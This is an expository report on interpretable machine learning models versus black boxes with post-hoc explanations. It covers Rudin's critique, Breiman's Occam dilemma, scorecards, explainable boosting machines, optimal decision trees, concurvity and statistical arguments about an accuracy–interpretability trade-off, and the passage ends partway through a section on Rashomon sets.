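# Interpretable models, explained black boxes and the question of lost accuracy

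## Reading a model and explaining its output

A predictive model is a procedure that takes known facts about a case and returns a guess about something unknown. Banks use them to guess which borrowers will not repay, and courts use them to estimate who will be arrested again after release. Some models are short enough for a person to read. Others contain thousands or billions of numbers, and the people who rely on them get a separate, simpler account of what the model does. Researchers disagree about how far to trust that account. They also disagree about whether unreadable models are necessary, which depends largely on how much less accurate, if at all, readable models are.

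### A rule list, a network and their scores

For example, a bank may want to predict loan defaults. The facts it has about each applicant (income, debts, missed payments, time in the current job) are the *features*, and the outcome it wants to predict (default or repayment) is the *label*. Its records are *tabular data*, with one applicant per row and one feature per column. Each column means something on its own, unlike a single pixel of a photograph.

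Suppose the bank fits two models to these records. One is a list of three rules, which a clerk applies in order:

- If the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year, predict default.
- Otherwise, if debts exceed half of yearly income and the applicant has held the current job for under a year, predict default.
- Otherwise, if the loan exceeds a year's income, predict default.

The model predicts that everyone else will repay. The other model is a neural network. It multiplies the features by numerical weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple curve and feeds the output into another layer of the same kind. The network has thousands of weights, and nobody can say what any one of them stands for. So the bank also fits a *surrogate*, a small readable model trained to copy the network's predictions rather than to match what borrowers actually did. The surrogate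 gives the same answer as the network for 90% of the applicants the bank checks, and this percentage is called its *fidelity*.

To score the models, the bank holds back some old loans, fits the models on the rest, and compares the predictions for the held-back loans with what those borrowers did. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, a philosophical paper on accuracy and interpretability, point out that "accuracy" in this debate normally means accuracy on such unseen cases. A flexible enough model can match its own training records almost perfectly, so a close match there is very weak evidence that it will predict new loans well.

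The simplest measure is *test accuracy*, the share of cases held out of training that the model gets right. It makes a model look better than it is when one outcome is rare. If one borrower in ten defaults, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 90% accurate.

The *AUC* (area under the curve) does not have this fault. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer, counting ties as half. Say two defaulters have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three repayers have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model orders five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUC still depends on who is in the sample. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, cite an example from fertility medicine in which many obvious cases had inflated a reported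 AUC.

When the label is a quantity, such as the sum the bank loses on a loan, the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. If four loans lose 0, 0, 3,000 and 5,000 dollars and each prediction is off by 500, the top sum is 1 million, the bottom sum is 18 million, and R² is about 0.94. Always predicting the average gives an R² of 0. On test data, a model can do worse than that, which makes R² negative.

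Even the best possible model may fall well short of perfect accuracy. Two applicants with identical features can have different outcomes, for example because one of them loses a job. If 70% of applicants with a certain profile repay, no model that uses only the profile can be right about more than 70% of them on average. This remaining randomness is called *label noise*.

Fidelity and accuracy are easy to confuse. Suppose the network classifies 800 of 1,000 test loans correctly and the surrogate disagrees with it on 100. The surrogate gets 700 right if all the disagreements fall on loans the network got right, and 900 if they all fall on the network's mistakes. So a surrogate with 90% fidelity may predict defaults better or worse than the network.

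### What "transparent" can mean

The rule list looks readable and the network does not, but "readable" covers several properties, and a model can have some without the others. Lipton (2016) distinguished three in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take in the whole model at once and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind a prediction. The loan list meets this standard. An applicant with one missed payment, debts at 60% of income and six months in the job gets past the first rule and stops at the second. Lipton notes that a very large model may need very little work to make one prediction. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a branching series of yes/no questions, might have 1,024 end points but need only ten questions for any one applicant, so a clerk could follow each case without ever having the whole tree in mind.

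*Decomposability* means that every part of the model, including each input, has an intuitive meaning. This rules out models with anonymous or heavily processed features ("if component 7 exceeds 0.31"). But a decomposable model can still be misread. In Lipton's example, a model predicts flu risk from a weighted sum of features, and the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include markers for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Someone who reads that weight as the effect of vaccination will be misled, even though they can see all the arithmetic.

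*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model (a weighted sum), mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on unseen data. Lipton wrote that deep networks had no such guarantee. This matters little to a refused applicant, but more to a bank that retrains its model every month.

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) arranges these properties as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This nesting holds only by stipulation, because a model can meet Lipton's definition of simulatable without being decomposable. For example, a person could apply three rules about anonymous components by hand without knowing what any of the components meant.

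Lipton concluded that no family of models is inherently interpretable. A rule list with 400 rules, or a very deep tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. To match a neural network's performance, linear models often need features so heavily engineered that the models are no longer decomposable. Researchers still use Lipton's scheme. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by the same three properties and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

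### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, it is a mistake for a bank to think it can get accuracy from a network and understanding from a surrogate.

If the surrogate matched the network for every possible applicant, it would be the same function in readable form, and the bank could discard the network. A bank that still needs the network must therefore have a surrogate that sometimes differs from it. At 90% agreement, the surrogate is wrong about the network's decision for one applicant in ten. A loan officer who cannot tell which applicants those are cannot trust the explanation, and Rudin concludes that the officer therefore cannot trust the network either.

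The first half of this is hard to dispute, but the second half needs some qualification. An officer who can run both models will see that the explanation has failed if the network refuses an applicant whom the surrogate would have approved. The officer lacks this check only when the surrogate is all there is to look at, as with a printed summary of "how our system works", or when the question is about a case nobody has run, such as what would happen if the applicant first paid off a credit card. A poor surrogate also doesn't make the network less accurate, though it does remove a reason for trusting the network beyond its test score.

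Rudin's further point, which she calls more important, holds despite these objections. A surrogate can give the same answers as the black box but use different features. For example, the network might use income and missed payments while the surrogate uses the applicant's postcode, which correlates with both. The two might agree 99% of the time, but "refused because of her postcode" would still be a false account of what the network computed, and comparing their outputs would not expose the error. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica's reporters approximated the score with a linear model that included race, and inferred that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin would prefer to call such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

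An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much. Rudin gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affected its classification. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look much the same on one photograph. Rudin and colleagues compare them to an estate agent who says that a house's price came from the roof and the backyard but doesn't explain how.

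The natural reply is that an explanation, like a street map, is useful partly because it leaves things out. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that scientists can gain justified understanding from an approximate account of a model's behaviour, provided that they define the limits of the approximation and test its reliability. Lipton adds that people also explain their own decisions after the fact, and that their explanations may have little to do with how their brains made those decisions. Lipton also warns that people who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may end up with plausible but misleading ones, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" to cover racial preferences.

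The comparison with maps holds for some purposes. An analyst who wants to know whether the network relies heavily on missed payments can get a useful hint from a surrogate with 90% fidelity, and then check it. The refused applicant is worse off, because she wants the reason for one decision, and an average over a thousand other people does not supply it. Popular tools such as LIME and SHAP do address single predictions. A traveller can also check the map against the street, but most people who receive an explanation of a black box have nothing comparable. The reply refutes the broader idea that an imperfect explanation is useless, but it leaves most of Rudin's argument intact, because that argument covers high-stakes decisions and the troubleshooting of models.

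Rudin's advice to use a readable model instead also depends on an accurate one existing. The surrogate's shortcomings are not evidence that none exists. Rudin and colleagues stress that a surrogate imitates one particular function, and someone who replaces a complicated function with a simpler copy should expect to lose something. The bank fitted its three-rule list to the repayment records rather than to the network's predictions, so the list could disagree with the network about many applicants and be right just as often.

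### Disputed words

Part of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. Rudin calls a model "interpretable" when its form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects known facts about the domain. In her usage, an "explanation" is a second model that accompanies a black box. Rudin and colleagues insist that interpretable machine learning is not a branch of "explainable AI" (XAI), a term they date to about 2016. Others use "explainable" as the broader term. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on clinical decision support, treats interpretable algorithms as one way to achieve explainability.

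In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues follow Rudin in using "interpretable" for a class of models that includes decision trees, linear models and rule lists. They define "explainability" as the extent to which a user can accurately predict and understand a model's output. The user needs to understand what the model does, but not necessarily how it works. By this definition, a neural network could be more explainable than a rule list, and in their user study the black boxes were at least as explainable as the interpretable models.

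In *What is Interpretability?*, the philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks are already explainable because four familiar accounts of scientific explanation apply to them as to any other phenomenon. They blame the field's confusion on authors who shift between different meanings of the same terms. As Grote and Buchholz summarise their view, a person interprets a complicated explanation by turning it into a more understandable one. On this view, the network's weights, together with the arithmetic that leads from an application to a refusal, can count as an explanation that nobody has yet interpreted, and a surrogate might be the result of interpreting it. Rudin would call the surrogate the explanation and reserve "interpretable" for the rule list.

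From here on, this report uses Rudin's terms without assuming that her conclusion is right. An *interpretable model* is one whose structure a person can read and follow from input to output. A *black box* is a model that is too complicated for that or that its owner keeps secret. A *post-hoc explanation* is a separate account, produced after training, of what a black box does or why it gave a particular output. The term covers false accounts as well as true ones.

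### Where the trade-off claim came from

Philosophers and statisticians were weighing simplicity against accuracy decades before anyone spoke of explainable AI. The classic statement of the conflict in machine learning is *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, by the statistician Leo Breiman (2001), who graded two methods he had helped create. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which grow 50 or 100 trees on altered versions of the data and combine their votes, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Breiman wrote, "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors", and named this conflict the "Occam dilemma", after the principle that simpler is better.

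The evidence was a comparison on ten data sets. The forest cut the error on test cases from 12.4% to 3.4% in letter recognition and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes data.

Breiman thought the dilemma could be resolved by building the most accurate model first and studying it afterwards, since the goal was accurate information about how the features relate to the outcome. He illustrated this with data on 155 hepatitis patients and 19 features. Predicting survival for everyone gave an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, had an error of 17.4%, and a random forest 12.3%. Breiman then scrambled one feature at a time to see how much the forest's error rose, and it rose most for features 12 and 17. Judged by the coefficients of the logistic regression, the important features were 7 and 11, but those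 two features alone gave an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone.

In the same example, logistic regression on feature 12 alone had an error of 15.7%, lower than with all 19 features. Breiman found this single-input model by studying a black box, and it closed about a third of the gap in error between the full logistic regression and the forest. The exact figures are unreliable with so few patients, but the simple model he began with was plainly not the best simple model available.

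Rudin (2025) makes the same complaint more generally in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. She suggests that by "simple" Breiman meant linear models and trees from CART, the 1984 method he co-invented. CART builds and prunes its trees by rules of thumb and does not search for the best tree of a given size, so an accurate small tree may exist even when CART fails to find one.

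The claim reached a wider public through DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The funding call for its explainability programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It placed deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method and decision trees at the other end, but gave no measurements. DARPA offered to fund interpretable models, among other approaches, "even if their performance is less than optimal".

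A chart helped spread the idea of a trade-off between learning performance and explainability by placing families of methods on those two axes. Rudin reproduces a version that she attributes to the funding call. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha call it a "notional graph" and write more cautiously that there "seems to be" a tension. Turek's slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, also label the trade-off notional. Rudin objects that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. She also doubts that anyone could produce it fairly, since that would mean comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with deep learning from 2018.

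The chart also ranks whole model families, but by Lipton's reasoning a family has no fixed degree of interpretability. A bank needs to know only whether some model that its own staff can read matches the network's test accuracy on the bank's own loans. Grote and Buchholz count something as a trade-off only if nobody can satisfy both aims at once, so the bank has no trade-off if such a model exists.

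## How interpretable models are built

A bank that wants a readable model can fit a weighted sum, a sum of curves or a tree of yes/no questions. Each form can represent some patterns and not others. The fitting procedure also matters, because it may fail to find an accurate model even when the form allows one.

### Weighted sums and scorecards

Logistic regression, the method Breiman's random forest beat on the hepatitis data, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

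log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of default and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Taking the logarithm of the odds lets the sum be any number while p stays between 0 and 1. To fit the model, a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible.

A loan officer reads the model one weight at a time. If the weight on missed payments is 0.7, each further missed payment adds 0.7 to the log-odds, which roughly doubles the odds as long as the other features stay the same. One more missed payment therefore raises an applicant's risk from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 18% (2 to 9).

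The drawback is that each feature has a linear effect on the log-odds. Ten more years of age shift them by the same amount at 25 as at 65, regardless of the applicant's other features. An analyst can add nonlinear terms and interactions by hand, but has to guess which ones are needed.

A scorecard is a weighted sum whose weights are small whole numbers, so people can use it without a computer. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one that screens for sleep apnea. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, 2 more for an index of at least 40, and −6 for being female. Anyone who scores above 1 may need to come in for a test. A 65-year-old woman with hypertension and an index of 32 scores 4, so she screens positive. Without the hypertension she would score 0 and screen negative. Some scorecards also have a table that converts totals into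 probabilities, for example 15% for one point and 33% for two.

Scorecards go back at least to criminal justice work in the 1920s. For most of their history, people set the points by expert judgement, or by fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights. Rounding can make a model much less accurate. Suppose two features have weights of 5.3 and 6.1, and many others have weights between 0.05 and 0.31. Rounding to whole numbers changes the first two weights to 5 and 6 and all the others to 0, even though ten features with weights of 0.3 could together shift the score by 3 points.

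The alternative is to look for good whole numbers from the start. The computer minimises

average loss + C × (number of features with nonzero points)

over all cards whose points are whole numbers from −10 to 10. The loss measures how badly the card fits the data, and C sets how much accuracy a feature must add to earn its line on the card. A user can add further demands, such as a cap on false alarms, which rounding by hand could easily violate. The problem is hard because whole numbers leave no smooth slope for the computer to follow downhill. RiskSLIM, a method by Ustun and Rudin, solves it exactly with integer-programming software, and intensive care units use a card it produced to guide the treatment of critically ill patients. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues put the practical limit at thousands of cases and tens of features for about an hour of computing, which is slow for a doctor who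 wants to adjust a constraint and try again.

### Sums of curves

A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

E[y] is the expected outcome. The *link function* g gives the log-odds when the outcome is yes or no, and usually leaves E[y] unchanged when the outcome is a quantity such as a loss in dollars. Each f can be a curve, so the risk might fall from age 20 to 45 and rise again after 60. A person reads the model by plotting each curve.

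The traditional way to fit the curves is *backfitting*. The computer holds all the curves but one fixed, refits that one to whatever the others leave unexplained, and moves on to the next until nothing changes much. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as free software from Microsoft, builds its curves out of small trees instead. It can also add terms for pairs of features:

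g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, describe the fitting of the single-feature curves step by step. Applied to the dollars a bank loses on each loan, it goes like this:

1. The program sorts the values of each feature into bins with about the same number of borrowers in each. All the curves start at zero, and the first prediction for everyone is the average loss.
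2. Using only the first feature, say missed payments, it fits a very small tree to the *residuals*, the actual losses minus the predicted ones. Suppose that one borrower in six missed two or more payments, and that these borrowers cost the bank $1,000 more than predicted on average, while the rest cost $200 less.
3. It multiplies those numbers by a low learning rate, such as 0.01, and adds them to the curve. The curve for missed payments is now at +10 from two missed payments upwards and at −2 below that.
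4. It recalculates the residuals and does the same for the second feature, then for the third, and so on to the last.
5. It returns to the first feature and starts another round. The privacy experiments in that paper used 300 rounds, and the *InterpretML* paper recommends 5,000 for the best results.

For a yes/no outcome, the residual is the label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability.

A model made of thousands of trees would normally be a black box, but the EBM is interpretable because each of its trees uses only one feature. A thousand step functions of age add up to one step function of age, so the program can merge all the age trees into a single table of bins and values. In ordinary boosting, each tree can use whichever features help most at that step. The EBM instead takes the features in fixed turns with a low learning rate, which prevents a pattern from being attributed entirely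 to one feature merely because that feature came first.

To add pairs, the standard method first fits the single curves, then ranks pairs of features by how much each would reduce the remaining error. Readers see each chosen pair as a coloured map. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) fitted EBMs to hourly bike rentals, and adding pairs cut the typical error from about 100 rentals to 49. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) shows one reason pairs help. Rentals peak at the morning and evening commute on working days but have one broad peak around midday on days off, and a single curve for the hour has to average the two patterns.

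The program makes a prediction by looking up one value per term and adding these values to a baseline. Koike works through an example for a passenger on the *Titanic*, using a small model with three pairwise terms. The baseline is −0.010 and the terms contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. The second term accounts for nearly all of the total, which is about −1.92 on the log-odds scale. This corresponds to a 13% chance of survival for the passenger, who died.

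Programs usually shift each curve so that it averages zero over the training data. A positive value then means that the feature pushes this person's prediction above the average. But the height of a curve is an estimate, and a bump at age 52 may reflect a few unlucky borrowers. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, note that the usual check is to refit the model on many resampled versions of the data, which takes a lot of computing. They changed the procedure to average the trees instead of summing them, which let them calculate a margin of error around each curve without the repeated refitting.

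### Greedy and optimal trees

A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and gives everyone in a leaf the same prediction:

f(x) = Σ c_l × [x falls in leaf l]

The bracket equals 1 for the leaf the case reaches and 0 for all the others, and c_l is the prediction for leaf l. A person reads a tree by following one path from the top. Questions further down apply only to cases that took a particular route, so a tree, unlike a sum of single-feature curves, can treat missed payments one way for new employees and another way for everyone else.

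CART, the method Breiman helped invent, is *greedy*. It tries every feature and every cut-off, keeps the split that leaves the two sides least mixed, and repeats this within each side. It may prune branches at the end, but it never goes back to replace a bad early split. CART measures how mixed a group is with the *Gini impurity*, 1 − p₀² − p₁², where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the two outcomes. The impurity is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a pure group.

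*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) illustrates the method with 20 passengers, of whom 7 survived, which gives an impurity of 0.455. Suppose a split puts 5 survivors and 6 dead on one side, and 2 survivors and 7 dead on the other. The best guess is still "died" on both sides, so the number of errors stays at seven. But the average impurity falls to 0.428, because one side is now purer, and a later split may be able to build on that. A greedy method needs a measure that reflects such partial progress. In the largest comparison of greedy and optimal trees so far, on 109 data sets, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, found that CART did significantly better with measures like Gini than with a plain count of errors. The result was the opposite for methods that search for the best whole tree.

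GOSDT (Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) is one of those methods. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, designed it to find the tree with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

With λ at 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct more than 1% of the cases to be worth adding. The number of possible trees grows very rapidly with the number of features, and finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly. GOSDT avoids most of the search by proving that large groups of trees cannot contain the best one.

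Suppose the best tree so far has four leaves and misclassifies 120 of 1,000 loans, for a score of 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16. The program then considers a half-built tree with three leaves, two of which are final and together misclassify 130 loans. Even if further splits removed every error from the third leaf without adding to the leaf penalty, the score could not fall below 0.13 + 0.03 = 0.16. The program can therefore discard this tree and skip every tree that could grow from it. Some borrowers with identical features had different outcomes, so no tree can classify them all correctly, and the program can count these unavoidable errors in advance.

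The program also reuses work. If no borrower earns between 20,000 and 20,500 dollars, a cut at either figure divides the borrowers the same way. GOSDT identifies each subproblem by the cases it contains, so it solves the subproblem only once. For every subproblem it keeps a lower bound (no tree can do better than this) and an upper bound (some tree does at least this well). When the two bounds are equal for the whole data set, the program has proved that its tree is the best. If the user stops it early, it reports the remaining gap between them. CART gives no such information, so a bank with a poor CART tree cannot tell whether small trees are unsuited to its loans or CART missed a good one.

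On Monk 2, a classic test data set, Rudin and colleagues show a CART tree with 16 leaves that gets 69% of the test cases right and a GOSDT tree with 9 leaves that gets 73%. Van der Linden and colleagues, using a different optimal method, also found smaller and more accurate trees on average across their 109 data sets. They note that earlier reports of optimal trees gaining one or two percentage points over CART came from comparisons that held both methods to the same depth limit. Without that limit, CART can match or exceed the optimal tree's accuracy, but in their experiments with growing amounts of data its trees were always larger, and therefore harder to read.

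They also tested the old objection that such a thorough search will fit quirks of the training data. When they tuned the tree size properly, which some earlier studies had not done, optimal trees were less prone to this than greedy ones.

Computing time is a more serious obstacle. CART runs almost as fast as a computer can sort the data. An optimal method needs yes/no features, and one numeric column such as income can turn into thousands of them, one for each possible cut-off. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues put the limit at thousands of cases and tens of yes/no features in about ten minutes. Van der Linden and colleagues now report runs on hundreds of thousands of cases, though they allowed only about ten cut-offs per numeric feature. A later version of GOSDT, in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021), speeds up the search with guesses taken from a boosted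 model, which is less readable than the tree it helps to find.

### A pattern that no single feature reveals

A small example shows the weakness of greedy splitting. Suppose a bank's borrowers earn either dollars or euros, their loans are in either dollars or euros, and a borrower defaults exactly when the two currencies differ. The bank has 100 borrowers for each of the four combinations of income and loan currency.

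| | Loan in dollars | Loan in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Earns dollars | 100 repay | 100 default |
| Earns euros | 100 default | 100 repay |

Computer scientists call this pattern XOR, short for "exclusive or". If CART splits on the currency of income, each side has 100 defaults and 100 repayments, so the impurity stays at 0.5. Splitting on the currency of the loan gives the same result. If the data also include an irrelevant feature, such as the last digit of a phone number, it will probably correlate slightly with default by chance, and CART will split on it instead. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) proves a version of this result, in which a greedy learner picks a noise feature over both of the relevant ones.

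*On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023) points out that XOR is itself a tree of depth two, so the tree form is not at fault. The tree splits on one currency, then the other, and all four leaves are pure. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) shows that CART finds the rest of the tree by itself if someone forces the correct first split. GOSDT finds the whole tree without this help because it scores whole trees. With λ at 0.01, where lower scores are better, predicting the same outcome for everyone scores 0.51, a tree with one split scores 0.52, and the full tree with four leaves scores 0.04.

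An additive model, by contrast, fails because of its form. In the round-robin procedure, the residuals average zero on both sides of the split in each currency's tree, so the tree adds nothing. The curves stay flat and every borrower gets a predicted risk of 50%. Even curves chosen by hand would put at least one of the four groups on the wrong side of the cut-off. In any sum f₁(income) + f₂(loan), the two matching combinations have the same total score as the two mismatched ones, so the mismatched pair cannot both score above the cut-off while the matching pair both score below it.

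One pairwise term repairs the model completely if the program considers that pair. The term has a high value where the currencies differ and a low one where they agree. EBM evaluates pairs by how much they reduce the error, so it can find this one. According to *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, a neural-network variant called GAMI-Net considers a pair only if at least one of its features already has its own curve. Neither feature does here, so GAMI-Net would miss this pair.

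Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, worked out how much data the greedy method would need. If the two values of each feature are −1 and +1, the XOR outcome is x₁x₂. Its correlation with x₁ depends on the average of x₁ × x₁x₂, which is the average of x₂, and so zero. Each feature helps predict the outcome only after the tree has split on the other. For patterns like this, the number of cases CART needs grows exponentially with the number of features, while the number an optimal tree needs grows only logarithmically. The same lower limit applies to random forests, so replacing a single greedy tree with a black box made of many would not help.

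CART can learn interactions, but it has difficulty when two or more features matter only in combination. It can learn x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, for instance, because x₁ and x₂ each have an effect of their own, and the effect of x₃ becomes detectable once the tree has split on them.

Perfect balance is also rare, and Tan and colleagues say that their setting is unlikely to describe any real data set. If 60% of the loans in each income group were in dollars, then 40% of dollar earners and 60% of euro earners would default, and income currency would be a signal that CART could use. CART's difficulties fade only gradually, however, because by their analysis, halving the strength of such a signal roughly quadruples the minimum data that a greedy learner needs.

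### When a readable model is still hard to read

A reader can see the arithmetic in all these models and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. One cause is *concurvity*, which arises when a function of one feature nearly equals a sum of functions of the others. Suppose that every borrower started work at 18, so that years of work equal age minus 18. One additive model lowers the log-odds of default by 0.02 per year of age and ignores years of work. Another raises them by 0.03 per year of age and lowers them by 0.05 per year of work. With the baseline adjusted, the two models give identical predictions for every borrower, but the plot for age shows risk falling in the first model and rising in the second.

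Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, write the general case as follows. If h_i(x_i) ≈ Σ h_j(x_j), where the sum runs over the other features, then for any number Δ

Σ f_d(x_d) ≈ [f_i(x_i) + Δh_i(x_i)] + Σ [f_j(x_j) − Δh_j(x_j)]

The model can shift any amount of the effect from one curve to the others without changing its predictions. Making each curve average zero does not prevent this, because it fixes only the curves' heights, not their shapes. One experiment used outcomes generated from features 1, 5 and 6, where feature 5 was the square of feature 3 plus a little noise. A model with the three true features had a typical error of 0.528, and a model with feature 3 in place of feature 5 had a typical error of 0.539. The difference was about as large as the variation between training runs.

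Other researchers have proposed penalising curves that correlate with each other, but Zhang and colleagues doubt this approach. If two columns are identical, the penalty makes the model drop one of them, chosen arbitrarily. In another of their tests, the penalised curves were no longer linearly correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly. They think experts should see several equally good models rather than one.

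Because of concurvity, two EBMs can agree on nearly every case while using different features, just as a surrogate and its black box can. Each EBM's plots still accurately show how it calculates its predictions, so an auditor can rely on them to learn how the bank treats age, but they are much weaker evidence about whether older borrowers are safer.

The number of plots is another obstacle. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) uses a data set with 1,822 observations of patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and 369 features. An additive model could need a curve for each feature. Koike gives EBM's default as five pairwise terms per feature, which here would add 1,845 maps. Nobody will read all of these plots, even though each is simple to interpret by itself. Pairwise terms also spread one feature's effect over several plots. In the bike-rental model, seeing how the hour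 matters means combining one curve with seven maps. Koike also found that even on the small *Titanic* data set, with far fewer pairs than the default, the EBM's curves for age and fare were too irregular to show a clear trend.

Both of the 2026 papers on the bike data address this by restricting the model further. Koike's model allows only smooth, single-peaked bumps over pairs of features. With 15 bumps, its typical error was 66 rentals, compared with 100 for the EBM without pairs and 49 for the EBM with them. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* replaces the maps with separate curves for separate situations, such as one curve for the hour on working days and another for days off. This recovered 83% of the accuracy that pairs had added, and in a small study with 25 people, participants answered questions more accurately from the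 curves than from the maps. Both of these more readable models were less accurate than a model with a full set of pairs, but that model also counts as interpretable, so the bank cannot yet tell from these results how either kind compares with a black box. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that models that explicitly aim for few parts took significantly longer to train.

Pruning does not help if the features mean nothing to the reader, as in an additive model with one curve for each pixel of a photograph. For images, researchers have instead built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of known examples. Tabular data can have a milder form of this problem. If the bank's scorecard gives 6 points for a low rating from an outside credit bureau, and the bureau keeps its formula secret, the clerk can add up the points correctly and still not know why the applicant failed.

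## Mathematical arguments for and against a trade-off

One part of the dispute has a certain answer. A bank might consider every decision tree with at most 8 leaves, and then every tree with at most 800. The larger class contains the smaller one, so its best tree must be at least as accurate. Write F₁ for the readable class, F₂ for a larger class that contains it, and L(f) for the *true error* of a model f, meaning its error over all the cases it could ever meet. Then

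lowest L(f) in F₂ ≤ lowest L(f) in F₁

Restricting the choice to interpretable models can never make the best available model more accurate. But the best interpretable model may be as accurate as the best model overall, and a bank with data on a few thousand loans cannot identify the best model in either class.

### The price of a restriction

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines a trade-off as a case where the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. The accuracy that the bank then gives up is the "price" of interpretability, an idea the paper takes from *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas and colleagues, 2019). The size of this loss depends on how strict the bank is about what counts as interpretable. Suppose the best model of any kind has an error of 23%, the best 16-leaf tree 23.5% and the best 4-leaf tree 26%. The bank loses half a percentage point of accuracy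 if its staff can follow a 16-leaf tree, and three points if they can follow only a 4-leaf tree.

All these figures describe the best model in each class, but a bank has to choose its model using limited data. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the standard way to split the chosen model's error into two parts. The *approximation error* is the lowest true error in the class, and the *estimation error* is the extra error of the model the bank picks. Suppose small trees have an approximation error of 24% and an estimation error of 1 percentage point, while large trees have 22% and 4 points. The bank then ends up with a total error of 25% using small trees and 26% using large ones. Restricting the choice to small trees improves its predictions, even though the larger class contains the better tree.

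Estimation error tends to grow with the number of models, because among many candidates some will fit the training data by luck. For a class of M models and n training cases, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model's training error lies within

√((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

of its true error. With 1,000 loans and δ = 0.05, this margin is 7.3 percentage points for a thousand models and 12.5 points for a trillion. With 100,000 loans, the margins shrink to 0.7 and 1.3 points. These are worst-case limits, and actual errors are usually much smaller. Still, they show why the advantage of a small class fades as data accumulate, while any gap in approximation error stays where it was.

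In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) apply this theory to the demand for interpretability. They treat the demand as an instruction to pick the model with the lowest training error from the interpretable ones only. This restriction can raise the true error of the chosen model in some cases but not in others, which can explain why some researchers observe a trade-off and others do not. General theory alone doesn't determine which result to expect, so anyone who predicts a particular one needs a further argument about the data.

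### Many good models

Rudin's side has such an argument. It starts from Breiman's remark that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in conflicting ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the remark into something measurable. For a class F and a margin θ, the *Rashomon set* is

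R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

Here L̂ is the error on the training data and f̂ is the model in F with the lowest training error. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class that belongs to this set:

Rashomon ratio = volume of R(F, θ) / volume of F

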